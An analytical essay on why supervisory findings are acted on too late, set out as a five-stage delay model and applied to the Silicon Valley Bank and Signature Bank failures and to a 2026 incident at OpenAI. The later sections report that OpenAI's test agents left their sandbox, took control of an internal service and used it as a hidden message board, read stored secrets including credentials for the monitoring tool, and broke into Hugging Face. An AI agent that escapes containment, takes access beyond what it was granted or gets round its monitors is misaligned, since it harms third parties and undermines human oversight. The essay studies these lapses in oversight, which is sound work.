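# Supervisory findings that come too late, and the timing of AI oversight

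## How a supervisor's finding becomes action, and where time is lost

Auditors, bank examiners and safety teams look for dangers so that somebody can remove them before they do harm. But a reviewer can find a problem and report it in writing to the people responsible, and the failure can still happen before anyone fixes it. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, two American banks that collapsed in March 2023. Early signs also went unheeded before AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

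A supervisory finding is a problem that an auditor, examiner or internal reviewer has identified and recorded. Escalation means taking a stronger measure, such as issuing a binding order after a warning, or referring the finding to a higher decision-maker. Remediation means fixing the problem and confirming that the fix works.

### Five stages between a danger and its removal

Detection lasts from the moment a danger arises until somebody notices it. Reporting lasts until the finding reaches a person with the authority to act, and decision until that person orders a remedy or accepts the risk. Then come the repair itself and verification, the check that the repair has worked. The total delay is the sum of the five:

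total delay = detection + reporting + decision + repair + verification

Oversight is late when this sum exceeds the time to failure, counted from the same starting moment.

In an invented case, a company lets AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) write and run code on its internal network, and a configuration error connects them to the open internet. The company checks permissions every 40 days, an interval called the review cycle. The error occurs midway through a cycle, so 20 days pass before anyone notices. The reviewer takes 2 days to write up and deliver the finding. A committee takes 45 days to decide, because the repair would delay a product launch. Engineers spend 25 days rebuilding the access controls and 8 days testing them. The repair is finished 100 days after the error, but on day 80 an agent uses the open connection to damage another company's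 systems.

| Stage | Days | Total delay if the company halves this stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 90 |
| Reporting | 2 | 99 |
| Decision | 45 | 77.5 |
| Repair | 25 | 87.5 |
| Verification | 8 | 96 |

Only a faster decision would have allowed action before the failure. Reporting was the shortest stage, at two days, so halving it would have saved only one. Speeding up one stage helps in proportion to that stage's share of the total time, so a reformer needs to know the shares first.

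The company could also have acted in time by cutting the agents' connection on day 22 and letting the committee debate the lasting repair for as long as it liked. This kind of containment postpones the failure, which leaves more time for the five stages even though they are as slow as before.

AI companies publish figures for these delays only sporadically. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies to measure and add up three lags: from an agent's action to an alert by the automatic monitor, from the alert to human review, and from review to mitigation. Their example is a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but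 the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. The last lag took 150 of the roughly 168 minutes, so perfect detection and an instant handover would together have saved only 18 minutes. The disclosed figures do not separate the time spent deciding from the time spent carrying out the stop, although these two delays need different remedies.

Stages also take longer when work piles up. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 alerts from an incident. Pistillo and colleagues concede that staff could probably work faster in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe one.

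Time to failure varies even more than delay does. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a paper on automated enforcement, cites a case documented by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder moved from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. The paper concludes that a process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene in that time. OpenAI reached a similar view in August 2026, when it called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". This is surely right for the final seconds of an attack. But the weakness that let the intruder in may have existed for months, and a supervisor who found it early would have had time for all five stages. Whether human oversight is hopeless or merely slow therefore depends a good deal on whether one counts from the start of the attack or from the appearance of the weakness.

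Some dangers never enter the process because nobody is monitoring for them. *Governing at Machine Speed* also cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed.

### The three parts of a deadline

Lawmakers and supervisors who want to limit how long a stage takes usually set a deadline. Every deadline has a start event, a length, and a default on expiry, which is what happens if nobody acts in time.

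The event that starts a deadline is easy to overlook and to dispute. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop an AI system, notes that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its significance only in a July audit. A deadline that ran from "discovery" could have begun in either month. In such a case, whoever decides which event counts can move the deadline by about two months, however many days the rule allows.

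The default for a missed deadline matters most when the people who must decide would rather not. Suppose the committee in the invented case had 10 days to decide, with no default if it missed the deadline. It could let the date pass, and the agents would keep their connection until the decision came after 45 days, as before. Suppose instead that it had 30 days, after which the connection would close until the committee decided. Although this deadline is three times as long, it would remove the immediate danger by day 52 at the latest, four weeks before the failure.

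Something close to the weaker version exists in practice. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that companies expect staff who receive an alert either to dismiss it as false or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. They expect a relevant share of reviews to take substantially longer. Thirty minutes is a demanding target, but the agent can keep working until somebody pauses it, even after the target is missed.

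Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the opposite default for agents in ordinary use. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. They compare this to a sunset clause, under which a law lapses if the legislature does nothing. Defaults can also work in a developer's favour. If a regulator has 60 days to object to a release and its silence counts as consent, the release goes ahead when the regulator misses the deadline.

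### Who oversees AI developers

The argument about timing mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places them at the top of a wider class, foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many different applications. Companies increasingly run these models as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Delay therefore matters more with an agent than with a chatbot that waits for its next question, because the agent keeps acting while a finding about it awaits a response.

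The developers' own staff are the first overseers. They run the monitors, review the alerts and test new models, usually under a safety framework, which is the company's published policy on which safeguards each capability or risk requires. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, such as a commitment to add specified security measures and controls before release if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found little outside assessment of whether companies comply, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

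Hired auditors and evaluators work from outside the company. An audit formally reviews whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures, while an evaluation tests what a model can do and where it is vulnerable. The two overlap in practice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole as well as its individual models. Evaluators may also miss problems because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. Outsiders can report what they find, but the company decides what to do about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". They propose a written escalation path from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step and a person at the end who can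 order a halt.

Government bodies are the remaining group, and their powers are uneven. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California has a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. At the US federal level, Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a standard for what companies must disclose about their internal agents. Two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency authority. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current regulatory oversight as mainly retrospective and heavily dependent on information and analysis from the regulated firm. Its proposed remedy includes access to logs while a system is running, clear escalation routes and possibly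 the authority to suspend the system's use.

This division of labour causes delay even when everyone is competent, because the people best placed to notice a problem often have no power to order a fix, and each handover between organisations takes time.

### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

One older idea in the debate is the pacing problem, which is that rules change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book of essays edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, has the subtitle *The Pacing Problem*.

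Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Technical standards are not much quicker. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quotes a participant who complained that an international standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years. A rule can also become outdated while it is still in force. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count.

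In a survey of experts on European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), one respondent called the claim that law must trail behind technology an old argument and "not universally true", arguing that regulation sets out values and expectations to which new technologies must align. The objection has some merit, since a numerical threshold may become obsolete when models improve but a duty to report serious incidents does not.

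The pacing problem concerns how long a society takes to write a rule, while the five stages concern how long an institution takes to deal with a particular danger under the rules it already has. Even a supervisor with excellent, up-to-date powers can use them too late. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots and other AI with a physical body, links the two delays by treating governance lag as a form of the pacing problem that researchers can measure, partly through reporting latency and institutional response time.

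The other idea, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, explains why a careful official might wait. Policymakers who act before they have good evidence may impose a useless or even harmful rule, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be left exposed to serious harm. An essay from the American Academy of Actuaries gives reasons to wait. The effects of a new technology become clear only once many people use it, some inventions fail before then, and premature rules may regulate too much or too little. Early mistakes can also be hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that early design and policy choices shape what is possible later, but they conclude that officials should assess risks early and write rules whose thresholds and measures can be revised.

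Every finding raises the same dilemma on a small scale. If the reviewer in the invented case had cut the agents' connection on day 22, the company would have lost several weeks of their work, and perhaps no agent would ever have misused the connection anyway. A false alarm is a finding or trigger that leads to action when no serious failure would have followed otherwise. Nobody can count false alarms with confidence, because a successful early stop and a needless one look much alike afterwards.

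### Five views on timing

People who want AI oversight to act in time disagree about where time is lost and how much delay is tolerable. Some want automatic consequences, with triggers set in advance that require a stated response as soon as they occur. Others trust supervisors' judgement and would give them strong powers and let them choose when to escalate. Some would require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities within a short, fixed period. Others would replace occasional audits with continuous review as models and companies change, or, in the words of *Frontier AI Auditing*, "Living assessments, not stale PDFs". Still others want an authority that can halt training, testing, internal use or release without the developer's consent.

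## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank: known problems, late enforcement

Bank examiners work in confidence, so outsiders seldom learn what they told a bank or when. The March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank are an exception, because several official inquiries published the dates of warnings, ratings and enforcement decisions.

### The ladder from finding to order

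The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised SVB jointly with California's banking regulator. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco handled daily supervision, under the Board of Governors in Washington. Signature's main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also runs the fund that insures deposits up to $250,000. Both agencies use stronger measures if a bank does not respond or if a problem is serious enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how they did this at SVB and Signature. The steps below come from its March 2024 report, *Bank Supervision*.

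| Step | Federal Reserve | FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Concern the bank can resolve in the normal course of business | Matter requiring attention | Supervisory recommendation |
| Serious concern that needs the board's immediate attention | Matter requiring immediate attention | Matter requiring board attention |
| Informal enforcement | Memorandum of understanding, in which the bank commits itself to repairs | Same |
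| Formal enforcement | Written agreement, cease-and-desist order or fine | Same |

The first two steps are supervisory findings. A bank has a "reasonable" time to deal with a matter requiring attention, and must start at once on a matter requiring immediate attention.

Besides issuing findings, examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The system is called CAMELS, after the initials. Liquidity here means the ability to pay depositors who want their money back. At the Federal Reserve, an overall grade of 3 generally leads to informal enforcement and a 4 or 5 to formal enforcement, so postponing a downgrade tends to postpone enforcement.

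A law known as prompt corrective action requires supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls below fixed levels. The law did not affect either bank until it was too late. The FDIC's Office of Inspector General (FDIC OIG, 2023) noted that Signature had counted as well capitalised, and the capital ratio of SVB's parent company at the end of 2022 was above the average for banks of similar size. GAO has therefore asked Congress to consider triggers that do not depend on capital.

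### Silicon Valley Bank from 2018 to 2023

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. The fullest chronology is in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. As early as 2018, examiners noted the bank's rapid growth and wrote that its risk management needed to keep up. In March 2019 they issued a matter requiring attention on liquidity, because the bank depended on a narrow group of clients who might withdraw large sums at short notice. In the same report they gave SVB a 1 for liquidity, since it had ample funds at the time. Its overall grade remained a satisfactory 2.

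Supervision of SVB became lighter as the bank grew. A 2018 law allowed the Federal Reserve to raise the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, so SVB stayed in the programme for regional banks. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, when its assets passed $100 billion. During the pandemic the Federal Reserve rated SVB a low risk and cancelled five planned examinations.

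In February 2021, examiners issued three matters requiring immediate attention on information technology and told SVB that an enforcement action would follow. They then dropped the action. SVB formally entered the programme for large banks in mid-2021, but its new supervisory team was not fully staffed until August 2022. In the meantime, the bank's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

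The new team soon found serious weaknesses, and on 2 November 2021 it sent SVB six findings on liquidity, including flaws in the bank's stress tests and in its plan for raising cash in an emergency. Some supervisors wanted to downgrade the bank that autumn, but officials in Washington and San Francisco decided they did not yet have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only a few months earlier. They put off the ratings by six months and examined the bank's governance instead. On 31 May 2022, that examination produced three more matters requiring immediate attention, on the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit.

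Sources differ slightly on the date of SVB's downgrade. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) dates it to June 2022 and the start of work on an enforcement action to August. The Federal Reserve's own review, usually called the Barr review after Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision who led it, records that supervisors presented the new ratings to SVB's board on 21 July and sent the formal letter on 17 August. The overall and management ratings fell to 3, while the liquidity rating fell only from 1 to 2, which was still satisfactory.

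The planned enforcement action was a memorandum of understanding, the mildest kind. Staff in San Francisco, two parts of the Board in Washington and the California regulator all had input on the text. They also waited for upcoming examinations in case there were findings to add. When SVB failed on 10 March 2023, the memorandum was still a draft on its way to California for another round of comments.

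SVB had 31 open supervisory findings at the end of 2022. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that this was about three times the average for the large-bank programme. The oldest finding still open when the bank failed was from June 2019. More than a third of the open findings concerned information technology or cybersecurity. Only one dealt specifically with interest rates, and supervisors issued it on 15 November 2022.

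Interest rates were central to the failure. SVB had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds when rates were low, and those bonds lost value when rates rose. A bank can leave such losses out of its reported capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature, but it has to take the losses if withdrawals force it to sell. SVB's unrealised losses rose from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than its capital of $15.5 billion.

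In June 2022 the Federal Reserve Board's surveillance team, which monitors data from many banks, listed SVB among those with the largest unrealised losses. It warned that such banks might have to sell bonds at a heavy loss if depositors withdrew their money. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the examiners responsible for SVB did not shift their attention to the problem. SVB, meanwhile, had bet that interest rates would fall and removed its protection against further rises.

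In November the examiners found that SVB's interest-rate models were unreliable. They proposed lowering its market-risk rating to 3, but planned to tell the bank in the first quarter of 2023, along with its other ratings. They scheduled a full review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023. In February, Federal Reserve staff used SVB as an example in a presentation to the Board of Governors on the dangers of rising rates.

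### Months for repair, two days for the run

On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. Within two days of the announcement, customers had withdrawn or tried to withdraw about 86% of deposits.

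By then 205 days had passed since the letter announcing the downgrade, and the liquidity findings had been open for 16 months. Neither period was unusual. In its second *Bank Supervision* report (November 2024), GAO estimated that 72% of the Federal Reserve's findings between 2018 and May 2023 closed within two years. The Federal Reserve has no standard deadline for fixing problems, because some are much harder to fix than others.

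SVB's depositors could leave at any time, and more than 94% of the money they held there was uninsured. That made it risky to give the bank a year to rebuild its stress tests, which would be reasonable for a bank unlikely to need them that year. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had a recent sign of the danger, having noted in a memo of 1 December 2022 that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew almost as much in one day.

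Federal Reserve officials told GAO that examiners may require temporary measures until a bank has completed a lasting fix. Such containment, described in the previous section, would have suited SVB. The Board imposed one restriction, in September 2022, limiting the parent company's freedom to enter certain financial businesses, for instance by acquisition. That may have discouraged further expansion, but it did not make the existing deposits more stable or the bonds easier to sell.

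### Signature Bank

Signature, a New York bank that lent mainly against commercial property, also grew quickly on uninsured deposits, many of them from cryptocurrency businesses. In 2018 the FDIC recommended that Signature improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan. Those recommendations were still open when the bank failed five years later. In 2019 examiners lowered the bank's liquidity grade to 3 and issued 18 more recommendations on liquidity and 12 on market risk.

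The overall grade nevertheless stayed at 2 until 11 March 2023, when the FDIC cut it to 5, the worst possible. New York's regulator closed the bank the next day. FDIC staff told GAO they had considered stronger action in 2022, but it would not have taken effect until the second quarter of 2023. On the day of the downgrade, they notified Signature that they intended to take enforcement action.

An internal team at the FDIC (2023) concluded that its own examiners should have lowered Signature's management grade to 3 as early as the second half of 2021, which would probably have brought down the overall grade and supported enforcement. Staff shortages were one reason for the delay. From 2020, an average of 40% of the New York office's posts for examining large banks were vacant or held by temporary staff. Letters to Signature often went out late, and in at least one case the office held back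 the results of a current review until it had issued the previous year's annual report.

Signature also failed quickly. Its depositors became alarmed after SVB collapsed and Silvergate, another bank with many cryptocurrency clients, announced that it would close. The FDIC team identified the depositors' alarm as the immediate cause of the failure and poor management as the root cause.

### What the failures cost

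In March 2023 the FDIC estimated that SVB would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion and Signature $2.5 billion. In May it lowered its SVB estimate to about $16.1 billion. For Signature, the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* gives an estimate of $2.4 billion as of late April.

These sums overstate the fund's net loss. The government had decided to protect all depositors at the two banks, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared further runs. According to GAO, about $19.2 billion of the original $22.5 billion was the cost of covering uninsured deposits. The law requires the FDIC to recover that part through special charges on banks, so most of the cost passed to other banks. By November 2024, GAO estimated the fund's net loss from both failures at $3.2 billion.

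### What GAO found about escalation

GAO found little wrong with how examiners communicated their concerns, which they had raised with both banks repeatedly and in writing. It checked 16 findings at SVB and 69 at Signature, and in every case the examiners had clearly described the problem or what the bank had to do about it.

The difficulty was deciding what to do when a bank failed to respond. Federal Reserve guidance lists ten factors for examiners to weigh before they recommend enforcement, including the number of open findings and how much they matter to the bank's safety. But it does not specify how many findings are too many or which problems count as material. At the end of 2019, three of SVB's 17 open findings already concerned liquidity or risk management. GAO concluded that the lack of measurable criteria could have contributed to the delay, and recommended clearer, more specific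 procedures.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Most of the SVB examiners GAO interviewed called the procedures clear and easy to apply, although a few wanted more detail. One asked for guidance on what to do when a bank has fixed only part of a problem. Federal Reserve officials defended the vagueness as deliberate, since fixed criteria might leave examiners little room to respond to new risks. The Federal Reserve still accepted the recommendation, and in August 2026 its staff told GAO they were still evaluating the procedures.

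According to the November report, the Federal Reserve aims to prepare routine enforcement actions within 50 days, but had set no limit for complex ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, tries to present a proposed action within 180 days of starting the examination that revealed the problem. If the Federal Reserve had applied that standard to the governance examination it began at SVB on 14 March 2022, the bank would have received a proposal by 10 September, six months before it failed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Federal Reserve has to coordinate with state regulators and cannot commit them to its timetable.

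GAO found that FDIC headquarters had no central record of supervisory recommendations, the lowest level of finding. When GAO asked for the data, staff had to assemble it from examiners' spreadsheets. Managers could not easily see which recommendations had stayed open too long, or whether the same problem was appearing at several banks. This mattered more after August 2023, when the FDIC told examiners to consider a stronger measure whenever a finding remained uncorrected at the next examination. Such a rule would have required Signature's examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019, though not to take it.

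The FDIC also did not formally require managers to consult the whole examination team before changing the team's conclusions about a large bank. Examiners at two of the four institutions where GAO conducted interviews said managers had substantially altered or deleted findings without their input. One lead examiner discovered that findings were missing only on seeing the final report. The FDIC objected that GAO appeared to have relied on individual interviews without hearing the other side. GAO replied that it had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because some feared retaliation, and had asked management follow-up questions. The FDIC generally accepted the recommendation on consultation, and by August 2025 it had built the central tracking that GAO wanted.

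### The dispute over causes

All the inquiries hold SVB's managers and directors primarily responsible. They disagree about why the supervisors were slow.

The Barr review puts much of the blame on policy. The higher threshold for stricter supervision delayed tougher expectations for SVB by at least three years. Senior Board officials also worried that examiners might impose the stricter standards early, which discouraged preparation as the bank approached $100 billion in assets. Under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. The review concedes that no formal policy required either, and that the pressure's effect on SVB is hard to judge. The evidence comes largely from interviews with supervisors, who had an interest in blaming their superiors.

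In a client update, Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, described the Barr review as essentially a self-assessment, which the staff had written in less than six weeks. The inspector general had more time and more independence. On Davis Polk's reading, the inspector general is harder on the supervisory staff, limits the effect of the 2018 law to the years when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and does not blame a less assertive culture. Quarles responded to the Barr review by saying that he had urged examiners to stop focusing on administrative matters and concentrate on dangers such as interest rates and liquidity. He cited SVB's 31 findings as proof that they had ignored him. Davis Polk acknowledges that there is no public transcript to confirm what he told them.

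Quarles's complaint has some merit. When SVB failed, its examiners had more than a dozen open findings on technology and cybersecurity and one on interest rates. The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that the large-bank team had focused on risk-management processes while the bank's finances deteriorated. It also criticised the regional team for spending too few hours on SVB and having too little experience with large banks, and the Board for having no plan to move banks from the regional programme to the large-bank one.

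But the two official accounts overlap more than Davis Polk suggests. The inspector general's interviewees also said that supervisors had wanted more evidence before downgrading SVB in 2021, and one Board official took the 2018 law as a message to reduce the burden of supervision. The examiners' decision to abandon an enforcement action in 2021 fits either account, and the two explanations for it could both be true. According to the Barr review, staff dropped the action because they thought policymakers would not support it. The inspector general describes a more ordinary sequence, in which examiners learned that the Board's lawyers would have to review the memorandum, consulted colleagues and the state regulator, and settled for monitoring the bank's progress.

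If the Barr review is right, most of the delay came between knowing about a problem and acting on it, and supervisors would have moved faster with earlier, stricter rules and a lower burden of proof. If the inspector general is right, part of the delay came earlier, because examiners did not look closely enough at interest-rate risk, the most important danger. In that case, quicker enforcement would have required SVB to improve its committees and audits while its bonds kept losing value. I would apply the first explanation to the liquidity and governance findings and the second largely to interest-rate risk.

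### Would earlier enforcement have saved SVB?

Finishing the memorandum in the autumn of 2022 would probably not have prevented SVB's failure if nothing else had changed. The draft drew on the examinations of liquidity in 2021 and governance in 2022. It might have led the bank to improve its arrangements for emergency cash, which would have helped in March 2023, but SVB had already had almost a year to make those improvements. By the end of September 2022, its unrealised losses came to 110% of its capital, so selling the bonds would have wiped out that capital.

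The better opportunity came in late 2021, when the new team first proposed a downgrade. Interest rates were still near zero and the losses were about a tenth of capital, so the bank could have reduced its exposure fairly cheaply. But an early start would not have been enough. If a memorandum begun on 2 November 2021 had taken as long as the real one, it would have been unfinished in late May 2022, when rates were already climbing. It would also have had to address the bonds and the uninsured deposits, neither of which the examiners had yet singled out as an urgent threat.

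The Federal Reserve OIG argues that earlier downgrades would have conveyed the urgency better and might have led SVB to act sooner, but it does not claim that they would have prevented the failure. SVB had left findings open for years and might have ignored a stronger warning too. The strongest argument for earlier action is that as interest rates rose, SVB's problems became more expensive to fix every month, so the bank could no longer afford a remedy that it could have afforded in 2021, well before the run began.

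## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

SVB's examiners had years to act on their findings. OpenAI had 46 days between the first sign that its AI agents were getting onto the internet without permission and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, without being told to by OpenAI, agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code.

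The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents could still use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

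The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. The day count starts on 26 May, although OpenAI says only that its staff first saw the forbidden access "around the same time".

| Date | Day | Event or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 0 | Agents get onto the internet, and an internal team sees instances of it |
| 27 June | 32 | Responders investigate an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
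| 5 July | 40 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 6 July | 41 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and completes its first repairs |
| 7 July | 42 | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | 43 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | 46–48 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 51 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
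| 19 July | 54 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | 55 | OpenAI makes the link and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | 56 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Agents were back on the internet 43 days after the first observation. The June alert came 14 days before the compromise of Hugging Face, and OpenAI detected its agents' activity 6 days after the compromise ended.

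Some press timelines differ from OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, followed Hugging Face's account and dated the start of the attack to 9 July. In OpenAI's chronology, agents broke into another company's application that day and later used it as a base. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* repeats a Wall Street Journal estimate that the notification took roughly ten days, but by OpenAI's dates it took nine, from 11 to 20 July.

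OpenAI described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. The software developer Simon Willison used that talk to build a chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It includes neither the May sighting by staff nor the June alert, so anyone relying on it would have thought that OpenAI first noticed a problem when Artifactory failed on 4 July.

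### What staff knew in May and June

The trouble began during training, before the hacking test. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did with the observation. The team detected the problem quickly, but the finding still had not reached the people who needed it when Artifactory failed six weeks later.

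On 27 June a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue, and agents kept using Artifactory heavily until it broke down a week later.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the information did not get from the people on call to their superiors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* oversimplifies by stating that the company "knew in late May". One team knew part of the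 story in May and the responders knew another part in June, but the leaders knew neither part when they had to decide whether to restart the tests.

OpenAI gives no reason for this. Perhaps the people who decided not to stop the run did not separately consider whether to tell anyone senior. A hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, which would have made the alert easier to treat as a by-product. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security staff deal with unusual network traffic, but agents cooperating against instructions are a concern for alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. Someone on call for security problems might well miss the importance of that cooperation.

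Nobody had brought the evidence to OpenAI's leaders, so they could not weigh it. In SVB's case, by contrast, senior officials knew about the proposed downgrade in 2021 and postponed it.

### The repair and restart in July

After Artifactory failed, OpenAI's responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found signs that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline the same day. They had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening the incident. OpenAI removed the login that agents had shared, blocked the route they had used to gain control, and restricted the requests agents could make. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory.

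Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The repair had therefore lasted for about a day of testing at most.

OpenAI lists these repairs but describes no test that the rebuilt service had to pass and names nobody who had to approve the restart. The restart would have been safe only if the agents had no other way out, or if somebody was watching closely enough to stop them when they found one, and neither was true. The repairs dealt mainly with the route to administrator control that responders had just discovered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that erasing the message board was a side effect of rebuilding the service.

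A quick check of the rebuilt service might have been reassuring, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. Agents later got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, so even a careful check could have missed them. But anyone who knew that agents had been getting onto the internet since May would have had good reason to watch the restarted tests closely. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

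### From the intrusion to its discovery

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and on 16 July it disclosed an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible.

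OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing because they had turned back to its own network. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say how much of that time was spent investigating and how much was spent deciding what to do.

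Investigators discovered the link to Hugging Face the following day, when they found its credentials among the agents' files. They contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish what had happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI then disclosed its role within a day, although European reporting rules may not cover a model that was never on the market.

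### Could OpenAI have responded earlier?

OpenAI accepts in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it writes "should have" instead, which implies that staff not only had an opportunity to respond earlier but ought to have taken it.

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A fair judgment of the staff has to rely on what they knew at the time and count similar signals that came to nothing. OpenAI has not published that count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff let pass one serious alert out of five or one out of five thousand.

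Staff could have acted in May without foreseeing the attack, because they had already seen agents break a rule against internet access. The sighting of an agent looking for a missing file was poor evidence that agents would attack another company. The attack surprised even specialists, including Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the incident (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

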